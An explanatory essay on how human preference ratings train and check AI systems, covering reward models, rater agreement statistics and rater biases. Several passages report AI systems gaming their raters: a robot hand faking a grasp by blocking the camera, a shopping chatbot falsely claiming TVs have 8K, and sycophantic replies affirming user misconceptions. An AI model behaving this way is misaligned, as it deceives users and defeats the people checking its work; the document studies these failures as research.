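# Human preference ratings as a check on the quality of AI outputs

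## What a preference rating is asked to verify

A preference rating is a person's judgement of which of two outputs from an AI system is better. The outputs can be answers to a question, pictures or pieces of code. The rater can be a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user who sees two replies side by side. AI companies collect large numbers of these ratings to train their models and to decide which of two models is better.

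Training on preference ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt and adjusts itself to get more reward. This suits games, which have a score, much better than scrambling an egg or writing a tactful email, which nobody knows how to write a score for. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found a practical solution in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Earlier researchers had trained programs on human rankings, mostly on simpler tasks, but this team made the method work with large neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People took three to five seconds on average to answer.

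The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the version for language models in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preference ratings on pairs of outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. This training adjusts the scores until the gap between two outputs' scores predicts which output a rater would pick. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, produces many outputs, the reward model scores each one, and further training shifts the policy towards outputs that score well.

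The reward model saves people's time, since a policy needs far more practice than people have time to watch. In the best-known experiment of 2017, a simulated robot learnt to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a rater made these in less than an hour, while the policy practised for about 70 hours. Everything the robot learnt about what makes a good backflip came from those comparisons.

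RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes it alongside supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs the code. In his account, preference ratings mainly contribute style and the subtler human preferences that are hard to quantify.

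### Two patches to a billing program

Suppose a company's billing program charges some customers twice when they change plans mid-month. An AI coding system writes two patches to fix this, and both pass the company's existing tests. A reviewer reads them, finds one shorter and easier to follow, and picks it. That choice is a preference rating. The company has the rating by the afternoon, but it will take six months to find out whether the patch bills customers correctly, as annual renewals, refunds and a change in the tax rate run through the new code.

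Output quality is how well an output serves the purpose it was requested for, which may differ from how good it looks. The patch's purpose is mainly to produce correct invoices. A verifier is a check that can contradict a claim of quality and does not depend on the judgement behind that claim. The company has a verifier if it reruns last year's accounts through the patch and compares the invoices with totals it knows are right. Checking six months of real bills would also work, but more slowly. Asking the reviewer to look again does not count, and having a colleague with the same habits read the same lines adds only a little.

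The reviewer's choice this afternoon is a foresight rating, because the reviewer makes it before anyone knows the consequences. If the company shows the reviewer the two patches again in six months, with the complaints and the corrected bills, the new choice is a hindsight rating. A hindsight rating is still a judgement, whether the consequences are real or simulated. The count of wrong invoices is a delayed outcome, a real-world result that bears on quality but that nobody can see until the patch has been in use.

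### A label, a check, and a check on the check

Much confusion about ratings comes from running together the different jobs that people give them.

In training, a rating is a label that records which of two outputs the reviewer judged better. Nobody has verified at this stage that either output is correct or that the reviewer was right, and the reward model fits the label regardless. In his chapter on preference data, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only preferred to the alternative shown. Both answers may be wrong, and a model can still learn something useful from the pair.

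A rating can also serve as a check on an automatic evaluator. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge and no human labels. They had good reason not to trust an automatic score by itself, because when they trained against a fixed list of criteria, the reward climbed almost to its ceiling while the stories' win rate against the untrained model's showed no consistent improvement. For their own method, a stronger model acting as judge gave the trained model a win rate of 73.9% on one fiction benchmark. Human raters preferred the trained model's output to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The human rating was a real check because people had no part in the training signal and could have disagreed with it.

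In the remaining job, the rating itself is checked against a later outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop in which a chatbot advises a customer, who then buys something or nothing. Another language model stood in for the human raters. As the chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily, but the value of the purchases fell and ended up below what the customers would have got by buying nothing.

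What a preference rating can verify depends on whether the same reviewers' ratings were used in training. If developers train a policy on ratings from a pool of reviewers and then ask that pool whether it has improved, a favourable answer shows that the policy now produces more of what those reviewers like. An unfavourable answer can expose a flawed reward model. Christiano and colleagues saw such a flaw when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, from a program standing in for the human rater. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and in Pong the policy sometimes learnt to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Anyone watching would have noticed this problem, but if the reviewers share a blind spot, asking them again will not reveal it.

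### Why judging can be easier than producing

The case for ratings is that people can judge things they cannot do themselves. Someone who cannot cook can still tell a good meal from a bad one. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which a person can recognise the right behaviour but could not demonstrate it, such as a robot's backflip, since no rater could have steered the robot's joints through one. A backflip can be specified with a formula, but writing one is awkward. OpenAI staff spent two hours on theirs, and the robot trained on it did flip, but much less elegantly than the robot trained on human comparisons. The researchers asked raters to compare behaviours rather than score them because people's comparisons were more consistent.

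*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks people want solved, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If that holds, a rater can train a system to do things the rater cannot do. The paper supports this assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are like this, which is roughly the conjecture that P does not equal NP. The paper names yes-or-no questions as an exception, because judging a bare answer takes about as much knowledge as producing it, although evaluation becomes easier again if the rater can also demand an explanation.

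The other argument for preference ratings is that often nothing better is available. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is for open-ended work such as creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanation. No program can mark such work right or wrong.

They also tested the assumption. Let G be the average quality of a single output from a model, and V(N) the average quality of the output the model picks from N of its own attempts. They count judging as easier than producing if V(N) is greater than G for some N. They had two small models write N stories each for a prompt, compare every pair and keep the story with the most wins. From N = 2 upwards, the chosen story beat a single attempt more than half the time. The advantage grew with N and was larger for the bigger model. However, a stronger language model judged the quality, so the result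 shows that a weak judge tends to agree with a strong one, but not whether the strong one is right about stories.

The analogy with P and NP is weaker than it looks. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an essay in the online debate about this premise, objects that the intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Whether "fix the billing program" is that kind of problem is what is in dispute. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples on both sides. A sudoku is slow to solve and trivial to check, but checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. Code that would be tedious to read can be checked in seconds with a good set of test cases.

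*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation (2025)* compared how well language models pick the right option from a list, produce an answer, and judge a given answer without a reference. On two popular benchmarks, one of them in mathematics, picking from a list was by far the easiest, and judging a single answer was almost as hard as producing one. A preference rating resembles picking from a list, except that both options may be wrong. Comparing may therefore be easier partly because it requires less of the rater. Deciding which of two patches is better is easier than deciding whether a patch works, and it doesn't establish that either one does.

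Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, bets that most of the things in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator and water bottle, are bad in ways that he never noticed when he bought them and that would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers do not see such flaws, so makers have little reason to remove them. One can reply that judging is still easier than producing, since a person who overlooks a refrigerator's faults probably couldn't build a better one. This is a fair defence of training on ratings, because a rater only needs to be right often enough to push the policy in a good direction. It does not help much if the rating is supposed to verify the result, because a reviewer can miss an error in a patch even when reviewing it is ten times easier than writing it.

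### Flaws that are hidden, and flaws that have not happened yet

Raters can judge only what they can see. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand, which was supposed to grasp an object, won raters' approval by placing itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The appendix to the paper by Christiano and colleagues gives a less obvious example. The standard scores for their robot tasks include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces in the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. Torque would matter for a real robot, whose motors wear out, but no number of ratings of such clips would have taught the robot to limit it.

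Code often contains flaws of this sort. A comment under Wentworth's post describes a buyer who outsources part of an app, receives a large block of code and has to decide whether it has security holes. Jan Leike argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are poor at finding every subtle bug in a large program, but much better at judging whether a particular line is a bug once another model has flagged it. In the billing example, a rounding error in a branch the reviewer skipped is already in the code during the review, and the reviewer could find it with more time or a better tool.

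When a flaw depends on later events, the rater has to forecast. Leike and colleagues say that unaided raters cannot directly evaluate delayed effects, such as those of a new gene in an existing ecosystem, or highly technical material such as machine code. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) describes the basic strategy as people evaluating a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. On this description, a rating is always partly a prediction, and the first difficulty Christiano lists is that consequences are hard to evaluate. Liang and colleagues add that raters form their expectations after reading the output, so a cheerful answer can make them more optimistic. The reviewer of the two patches may read every line carefully and still not know that the tax rate will change in the fourth month, or how the code will behave when it does.

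### When there is nothing further to be wrong about

Preference ratings can check the quality of a joke, a poem or a tone of voice, because quality in these cases is largely what people prefer. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. He says developers use preferences when there is no right answer. *The Future of Facts (2026)* similarly distinguishes factual outputs from aesthetic ones, which resist objective measurement. If a reader prefers the second poem, no later event will prove the reader mistaken. Other readers may disagree, and one rater may be a poor guide to a large audience, but the way to find out is to collect more preferences.

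In a shop simulated by Liang and colleagues, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely says that two of the models on sale have it. A satisfied customer who rates that advice highly is mistaken about the television. A rating can fail in this way only when quality depends on facts or consequences, and those are the only cases where it makes sense to ask for a verifier.

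Preferences about most useful outputs mix taste with forecasts. A reviewer who picks the shorter of two patches may like short code, and that preference deserves some weight in its own right because the reviewer's team will have to live with the code. The reviewer may also believe that shorter code breaks less often, which is a forecast that can be checked against later repair invoices. The rating records only the choice, so it does not separate the taste from the forecast. The reward model then combines both with tone, length, format and much else into a single number.

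## How comparisons become a score, and how far raters agree

A preference rating records a choice, but training needs numbers. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, reports that almost every developer reduces each rating to a chosen and a rejected output and then fits a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its original use was to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Each output gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

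P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds converts a probability back into a gap. If 73 of 100 reviewers prefer patch A to patch B, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the gap is about 1. If 90 of them prefer A, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is about 2.2.

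Training finds the scores by making a loss as small as possible. For each rating, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen output well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one well above the chosen one. If patch A's score is currently 1 higher than patch B's, a reviewer who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss, and a reviewer who picks B adds 1.31. Each rating for A also widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability that the model gave to B, while each rating for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73, the probability that the model gave to A. If 73 reviewers pick A and 27 pick B, these effects cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73), so training settles at a gap of about 1.

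In practice, nobody collects 100 ratings of the same pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. Many datasets have fewer. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts them with a public chatbot leaderboard that used 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models, more than 26,000 for each model. A typical output in a training set is compared with one other output, once. One comparison is far too few to estimate a separate score for each output, so the reward model computes scores from the text itself, and what it learns from one pair carries over to similar pairs. The 73% for any particular pair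 is therefore an estimate that depends on how raters judged other pairs.

### What the gap leaves out

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI's team shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the answers its contractors had written averaged zero. Raters also usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the scores would fit the ratings equally well if a different constant were added for each prompt. The ratings therefore don't show that a billing patch with a score of 3 is better work than a poem with a score of 1.

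The larger problem with using the score as a verifier is that no level of it marks the point where an output becomes correct. Two patches can score 1 apart because reviewers prefer the layout of one, whether both bill every customer correctly or both bill customers twice. Some teams let raters report that both outputs are wrong. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, gave raters the option of answering that neither response was valid. It then excluded those answers from the training data, which makes sense for a method that needs a winner, but leaves the reward model without examples labeled as having no valid response.

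The size of a gap is also easy to misread, because it reflects how often raters prefer one output to the other and doesn't directly measure how much the difference matters. Suppose two patches differ only in a misspelt comment. The difference is minor, but 99 reviewers in 100 pick the correct spelling, so the gap is 4.6. Now suppose two patches look equally tidy, but one bills customers twice and only one reviewer in five notices. Those who notice pick the sound patch and the rest split evenly, so the sound patch wins 60% of the time and the gap is 0.4. Sun and colleagues explain that the gap can be read as a distance in quality if raters make more mistakes when two outputs are close in true quality. That assumption is reasonable for clarity or tone, but it fails when a serious flaw is hard to see. They also argue that picking the best of several answers only requires the scores to be in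 the right order, but in the second example even the order depends on the fifth of reviewers who noticed the flaw.

The score also depends on whose choices it averages. Suppose half the reviewers like short patches and choose the shorter one 90% of the time, while the other half maintain old code and choose the longer, better-commented one 90% of the time. Each patch wins half its comparisons, so the gap between their scores is 0, the same as for two identical patches. If the first group makes up 70% of the pool, the shorter patch wins 66% of the time and the gap is about 0.7. No reviewer has a preference of that strength, since the gap is 2.2 for the first group and −2.2 for the second.

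Lambert traces this difficulty to economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms, one of which is that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. In Lambert's view, the ratings used in RLHF satisfy essentially none of the axioms, since people's preferences change over time, depend on how the question is put and can be circular when the outputs are complex. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. Fitting one score to a mixed pool of raters is in effect a voting rule, and the make-up of the pool decides close contests. That pool can be small. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022)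 describes an early stage at which roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data.

### How often two raters agree

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives some of the earliest agreement figures for language models. Paid labellers picked the better of two summaries and agreed with each other about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, about 80% on the easiest, and about 95% on pairs they had discussed.

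InstructGPT's labellers worked on a much wider range of tasks and agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and whose ratings OpenAI kept out of training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic reported a lower figure the same year, about 63%, but that is how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers, not with each other. Anthropic chose its most active crowdworkers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter anyone by agreement.

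A high agreement percentage may carry little information if one answer is much more common than the others. In *DelegationBench* (2026), two reviewers labelled 200 actions by AI agents as correct, incorrect or uncertain. These were labels on single actions, not preference ratings, but the same caution applies to any agreement figure. The reviewers agreed on 95.5% of the actions. One had marked 197 as correct and the other 192, so they would have agreed about 94.6% of the time even if they had assigned labels at random in those proportions. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is 0.9 percentage points out of 5.4, or 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When raters choose between two options about equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice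 the agreement minus one. InstructGPT's 73% then becomes 0.46, and Anthropic's 63% becomes 0.26.

Wang and colleagues had three to five raters compare each pair of answers on a scale from one being much better to the other being much better, with no middle option. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489 on the raw ratings. The team then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were more than two steps apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The team takes this as a sign of good reliability. The higher figures do suggest that the training labels are consistent, but discarding the ratings that disagree most will raise agreement in any dataset, so 0.489 better describes how far people agree when they compare the same two answers.

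Agreement can be lower still when the task is a matter of judgement. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support people's agency, 468 crowdworkers gave single scores to 900 replies. Agreement between one crowdworker and the average of the others was 0.320 on a scale similar to kappa.

Experts don't necessarily agree more often. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers read each group of three proposals and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and the team derived preferences from those scores. At first, one researcher's preferences matched those of the others 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not raise agreement with the two researchers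 outside the pair, which was 49% afterwards. That agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence.

To build a benchmark from this, Baig and colleagues kept pairs for which one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. Often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe the clearest cases in a collection where ordinary agreement was near chance. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes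 on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

### From agreement to accuracy

It is tempting to turn agreement into an estimate of how often raters are right, and under strong assumptions one can. Suppose one output in every pair really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

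a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and a rate of 63% implies about 75.5%. If each rater is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 93% in the first case and 85% in the second.

The calculation for 63% agreement assumes that crowdworkers and researchers are equally accurate, which is unlikely. If Anthropic's researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean that each crowdworker was right only 66% of the time, and a majority of three crowdworkers 74% of the time. For the initial judgements in *TASTE*, the formula gives each expert an accuracy of 62%. At that accuracy, each pair would need about 17 independent experts for the majority to be right 85% of the time.

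The summaries dataset can test this arithmetic. Single labellers there agreed with researchers 72% of the time on pairs that several labellers had rated. If labellers and researchers were all equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the majority of three labellers should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports 77%. Taking a majority would not have raised agreement if 44% of pairs were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin tosses, although that would also produce 72% agreement for single labellers. So on this dataset at least, much of the disagreement looked like scattered individual error around a shared view, and pooling raters removed some of it.

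The test cannot show that the raters' shared view was correct. Every number in the calculation would stay the same if "right" were replaced with "in line with what most raters would say". The formula also has two solutions, because raters who are right 16% of the time agree with each other as often as raters who are right 84% of the time. Choosing the larger number requires assuming that people do better than chance.

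A bias that all raters share makes this worse, since it raises agreement while lowering accuracy. Suppose reviewers compare 100 pairs of patches and are right 84% of the time on an ordinary pair. In 20 of the pairs, the tidier patch hides a rounding error, and nine reviewers in ten choose it. Two reviewers agree on 82% of those 20 pairs, nearly always on the wrong patch. Across all 100 pairs, they agree 75% of the time, compared with 73% if every pair were ordinary. From that agreement, the formula puts each reviewer's accuracy at 85%, but it is actually 69%. Taking the majority of three reviewers raises accuracy to 75%, while the formula gives 94%. Adding more reviewers with the same habits cannot raise it above 80%.

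Raters can agree because they share a bad habit. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The company had told them that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward honesty as well as helpfulness, but it did not expect them to check many facts. Raters who don't click on links will agree about such answers, however many raters there are. Paying raters to agree could also strengthen such a habit. The only way to find out how much of an agreement rate reflects accuracy is to include some pairs for which the right answer is already known.

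### What a reward model's accuracy measures

Developers usually test a reward model on ratings held out of its training. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output the rater chose. OpenAI split InstructGPT's labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, compared with 72.4% on labellers whose ratings were used in training. This was good evidence that the models had learned more than the quirks of particular labellers, although all the labellers came through the same two vendors and those in the experiment followed the same kind of instructions.

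Anthropic also checked whether the gap between two answers' scores predicted raters' choices as the Bradley-Terry formula implies. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings, it did so very closely. When the scores differed by 1, raters preferred the higher-scoring answer about as often as the predicted 73%. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the scores could be trusted to encode the probability that people will prefer an answer, as long as the answers resembled those in the training data and the users resembled the crowdworkers.

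These results show that a reward model can predict raters' choices. They do not verify quality, because the test counts a match with the rater as a success whether or not the rater was right. A reward model that could detect dead links would be marked wrong each time it avoided a rater's mistake. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's model made three errors with high confidence. In all three, the better answer included an admission of ignorance, while the other was thorough, sophisticated-sounding and misleading. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers want a good policy, and a reward model that classifies ratings well does not always produce one.

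The same point explains some results that sound more impressive than they are. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists on hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. A fairly small reward model trained on the experts' preferences exceeded the agreement between reviewers. In *HumanAgencyBench*, OpenAI's model o3 agreed with the crowdworkers' average score at 0.583, against 0.320 for a typical crowdworker. Neither result requires a model with more knowledge than the raters. If each rater follows the consensus 84% of the time, two raters agree on 73% of pairs, but a model that always gives the consensus answer matches any one of them on 84%, because its answers are less noisy. If the consensus is biased, the model will reproduce that bias.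 Bao and colleagues found that scientists favoured probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones, which may be sound judgement or excess caution, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

*TASTE* gives the same test to general-purpose language models, asking them which of two proposals the researchers preferred. In August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, compared with the estimated 77% for human researchers. Every other model scored within the range of chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. But with only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

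The models failed partly because they misjudged what the raters were looking for. The instructions told the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models gave weight to this even though they saw the same instructions. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had the same question. Low scores on *TASTE* are therefore good evidence that current models can't stand in for these researchers' opinions, but weaker evidence that the models' own favourites would make worse research. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which scores AI systems on how closely they anticipate the papers that human researchers go on to publish, likewise warns that the closeness of the match does not indicate the quality of the research. *TasteVal* (2026) avoids the problem by having at least two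 experts attempt each research problem with the same computing and time budget as the AI, and using the best human attempt as the standard.

### Asking raters for more than a choice

Choosing the better of two outputs doesn't show how much better it is, so some teams also ask raters how strong their preference is. Anthropic did this in 2022 but used the answers only to discard the weakest preferences, and gave the remaining comparisons equal weight. Wang and colleagues tested ways to use the extra information. Their most successful method multiplies the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", which has the same effect as counting a "much better" comparison three times. Such weights could reverse a result if applied to individual ratings. If two reviewers find patch A slightly better and a third finds patch B much better, A wins two to one when votes count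 equally but loses three to two when they are weighted.

On RewardBench, a standard test of 2,985 pairs with a known preferred answer, the weighted reward model scored 92.7 and the plain one 91.5. A different approach, which required a wider gap between scores for stronger preferences, brought no overall improvement. The weighted model gained in safety and in choosing between a good and a very good reply in conversation, but it scored lower than the plain model, 96.0 to 97.9, at telling correct from incorrect answers to maths and coding problems. These are small differences on one test, but they fit the idea that strength labels carry information about what people care about and not much about which answer is correct.

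Raters for the same dataset also wrote why they preferred one response. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to write a justification and then a verdict, it scored 88.1, against 90.0 for the same kind of model trained on the verdict alone. The justifications were more useful to developers, who can read them when two raters disagree to find out whether one overlooked something or the two wanted different things.

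### Mistakes, tastes and forecasts

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used written reasons in this way to examine Anthropic's published ratings. They first scored the data with eight leading reward models. All eight disagreed with the original rater in about 7% of pairs, and most of them did in a further 19%. Reward models are themselves trained on preference data, so their disagreement doesn't prove that the rater was wrong. The team therefore took 160 pairs, spread evenly over four levels of agreement between the original rater and the models, and had three new raters judge each pair and explain why. The new raters could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

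The reasons for disagreement differed sharply depending on who disagreed. Where all eight models and most of the new raters opposed the original choice, the original rater had simply made a mistake in 64% of pairs. In one, a user wanted ideas for a date other than board games, and the rater had preferred the reply that suggested board games. Where the new raters disagreed with each other, only 2% of pairs involved mistakes. In another 28%, the question had no common answer, such as where to go on a trip, when one reply suggests shopping and the other a zoo. In 29% the raters used different criteria, and in 37% they used the same criteria but applied them more or less strictly. A careless error tends to leave one rater disagreeing with everyone else. When careful raters divide more evenly, there may be no right answer for data cleaning or a majority vote to uncover.

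Differing criteria are the easiest of these to deal with, because a developer can ask about each criterion separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference, 69.00% when asked only which answer was more helpful, and 66.53% when asked only which was safer. Someone still has to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness, but that decision is now explicit instead of being made privately by each rater.

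The transcripts from *TASTE* show a kind of disagreement that rarely arises with everyday questions. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both errors. In 21% the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is closer to taste. The most common cause, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings or how future AI systems would behave. Researchers who disagree in this way are making conflicting forecasts. At least one forecast is wrong, and running the experiment could reveal the error.

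Reviewers for *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of choices that arise during long tasks, answered a second time after learning how each choice turned out. Of the 172 second answers that gave a clear preference, 170 matched the benchmark's label. These ratings were made in hindsight, so they required very little forecasting.

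## How often raters pick the correct output

Researchers can measure how often raters are right by giving them tasks with known answers, hiding those answers, and counting how many ratings match. In the billing example, the company could take a patch that works, make a copy with a known bug, and ask reviewers which is better. If 70 of 100 reviewers pick the working patch, reviewers like these are right about 70% of the time on bugs like that one.

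The answer key has to be more reliable than the raters, or the test only measures agreement. Tasks with answer keys can be checked without ratings, so they may differ from the tasks for which companies most need ratings. In most of these experiments, raters also judge a single output, for example as "true" or "false", instead of giving a preference rating. Comparing two outputs can be easier than judging one, so the results apply only roughly to preference ratings.

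### Scores on tasks with a key

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked 475 online workers whether the sentences were accurate. The workers could search the web and spent a little over two minutes on each sentence. Individual workers matched the answer key 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence matched it 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine scored 87.7%.

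Taking a majority vote improved accuracy less than it would have if the workers' mistakes were independent, which suggests that they shared many of their mistakes. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and a majority of five independent raters who are each right 75.1% of the time would be right about 90% of the time.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, covered more kinds of task, with 416 online workers and 3,957 items. Panels of three, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Neither number is a general success rate, because the team only accepted tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. For 800 of the items, pairs of chatbot replies, the "right answer" was just the preference of the person who had originally been in the conversation. The other tasks had firmer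 keys, and the results on the items set aside for testing varied enormously:

| Task | Panel of three people | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot carry out this plan or refuse? | 84.7% | 78.3% |
| Factual questions that call for a web search | 80.4% | 81.2% |
| Which statements about a culture are true? | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Is the AI assistant's last message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% |
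| Hard reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 49.2% |
| When do law or medicine call for treating groups differently? | 37.9% | 84.5% |

The last row is based on only about 60 questions, but the gap is far too large to be noise. The panels did no better than chance on deception, which was a yes-or-no question. A single accuracy figure for human raters therefore means very little unless it is reported with the task.

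*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test in which eight people each compared 12 pairs of conversations that ended in different answers to the same question. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72%. A language model assigned those scores, so they are a less reliable guide to correctness than a worked solution, and with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%. Many datasets drop ties, which hides how often raters see no difference in quality.

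### Long, confident and agreeable answers

Some of the errors are systematic. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed Anthropic's published ratings and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. The team also wrote pairs in which one reply corrected a user's misconception and the other convincingly agreed with it. Both people and reward models sometimes chose the convincing wrong reply.

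In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested how tone affects raters' ability to spot errors. They instructed language models to write more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the output. The crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in assertive text. This is worse than a preference for confident prose, because tone also distorted judgements of accuracy. Asking raters about accuracy separately helps when they weigh criteria differently, but it does not remove this kind of bias.

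More recent evidence comes from forecasting, where outcomes eventually show how accurate each forecast was. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared raters' scores for people's written reasoning with the accuracy of the accompanying forecasts. Raters were broadly right about which features of the reasoning were good or bad signs, but badly wrong about how much each feature mattered. Word count had the largest weight of any feature in predicting raters' scores, but a slightly negative weight in predicting accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, but raters hardly penalised it.

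Length is the easiest of these biases to measure, because a program can count words. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested a mock reward model that favours the longer answer. On difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between the replies of two unnamed models, this rule predicted the voter's choice 59.8% of the time. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large reward model, scored 59.3%, and the best judge in the comparison, a group of language models voting together, scored 68.6%. When the task was to tell correct from incorrect answers, favouring length scored 46% on average. On programming problems it scored 31%, far below chance, because longer answers were much more likely to be wrong.

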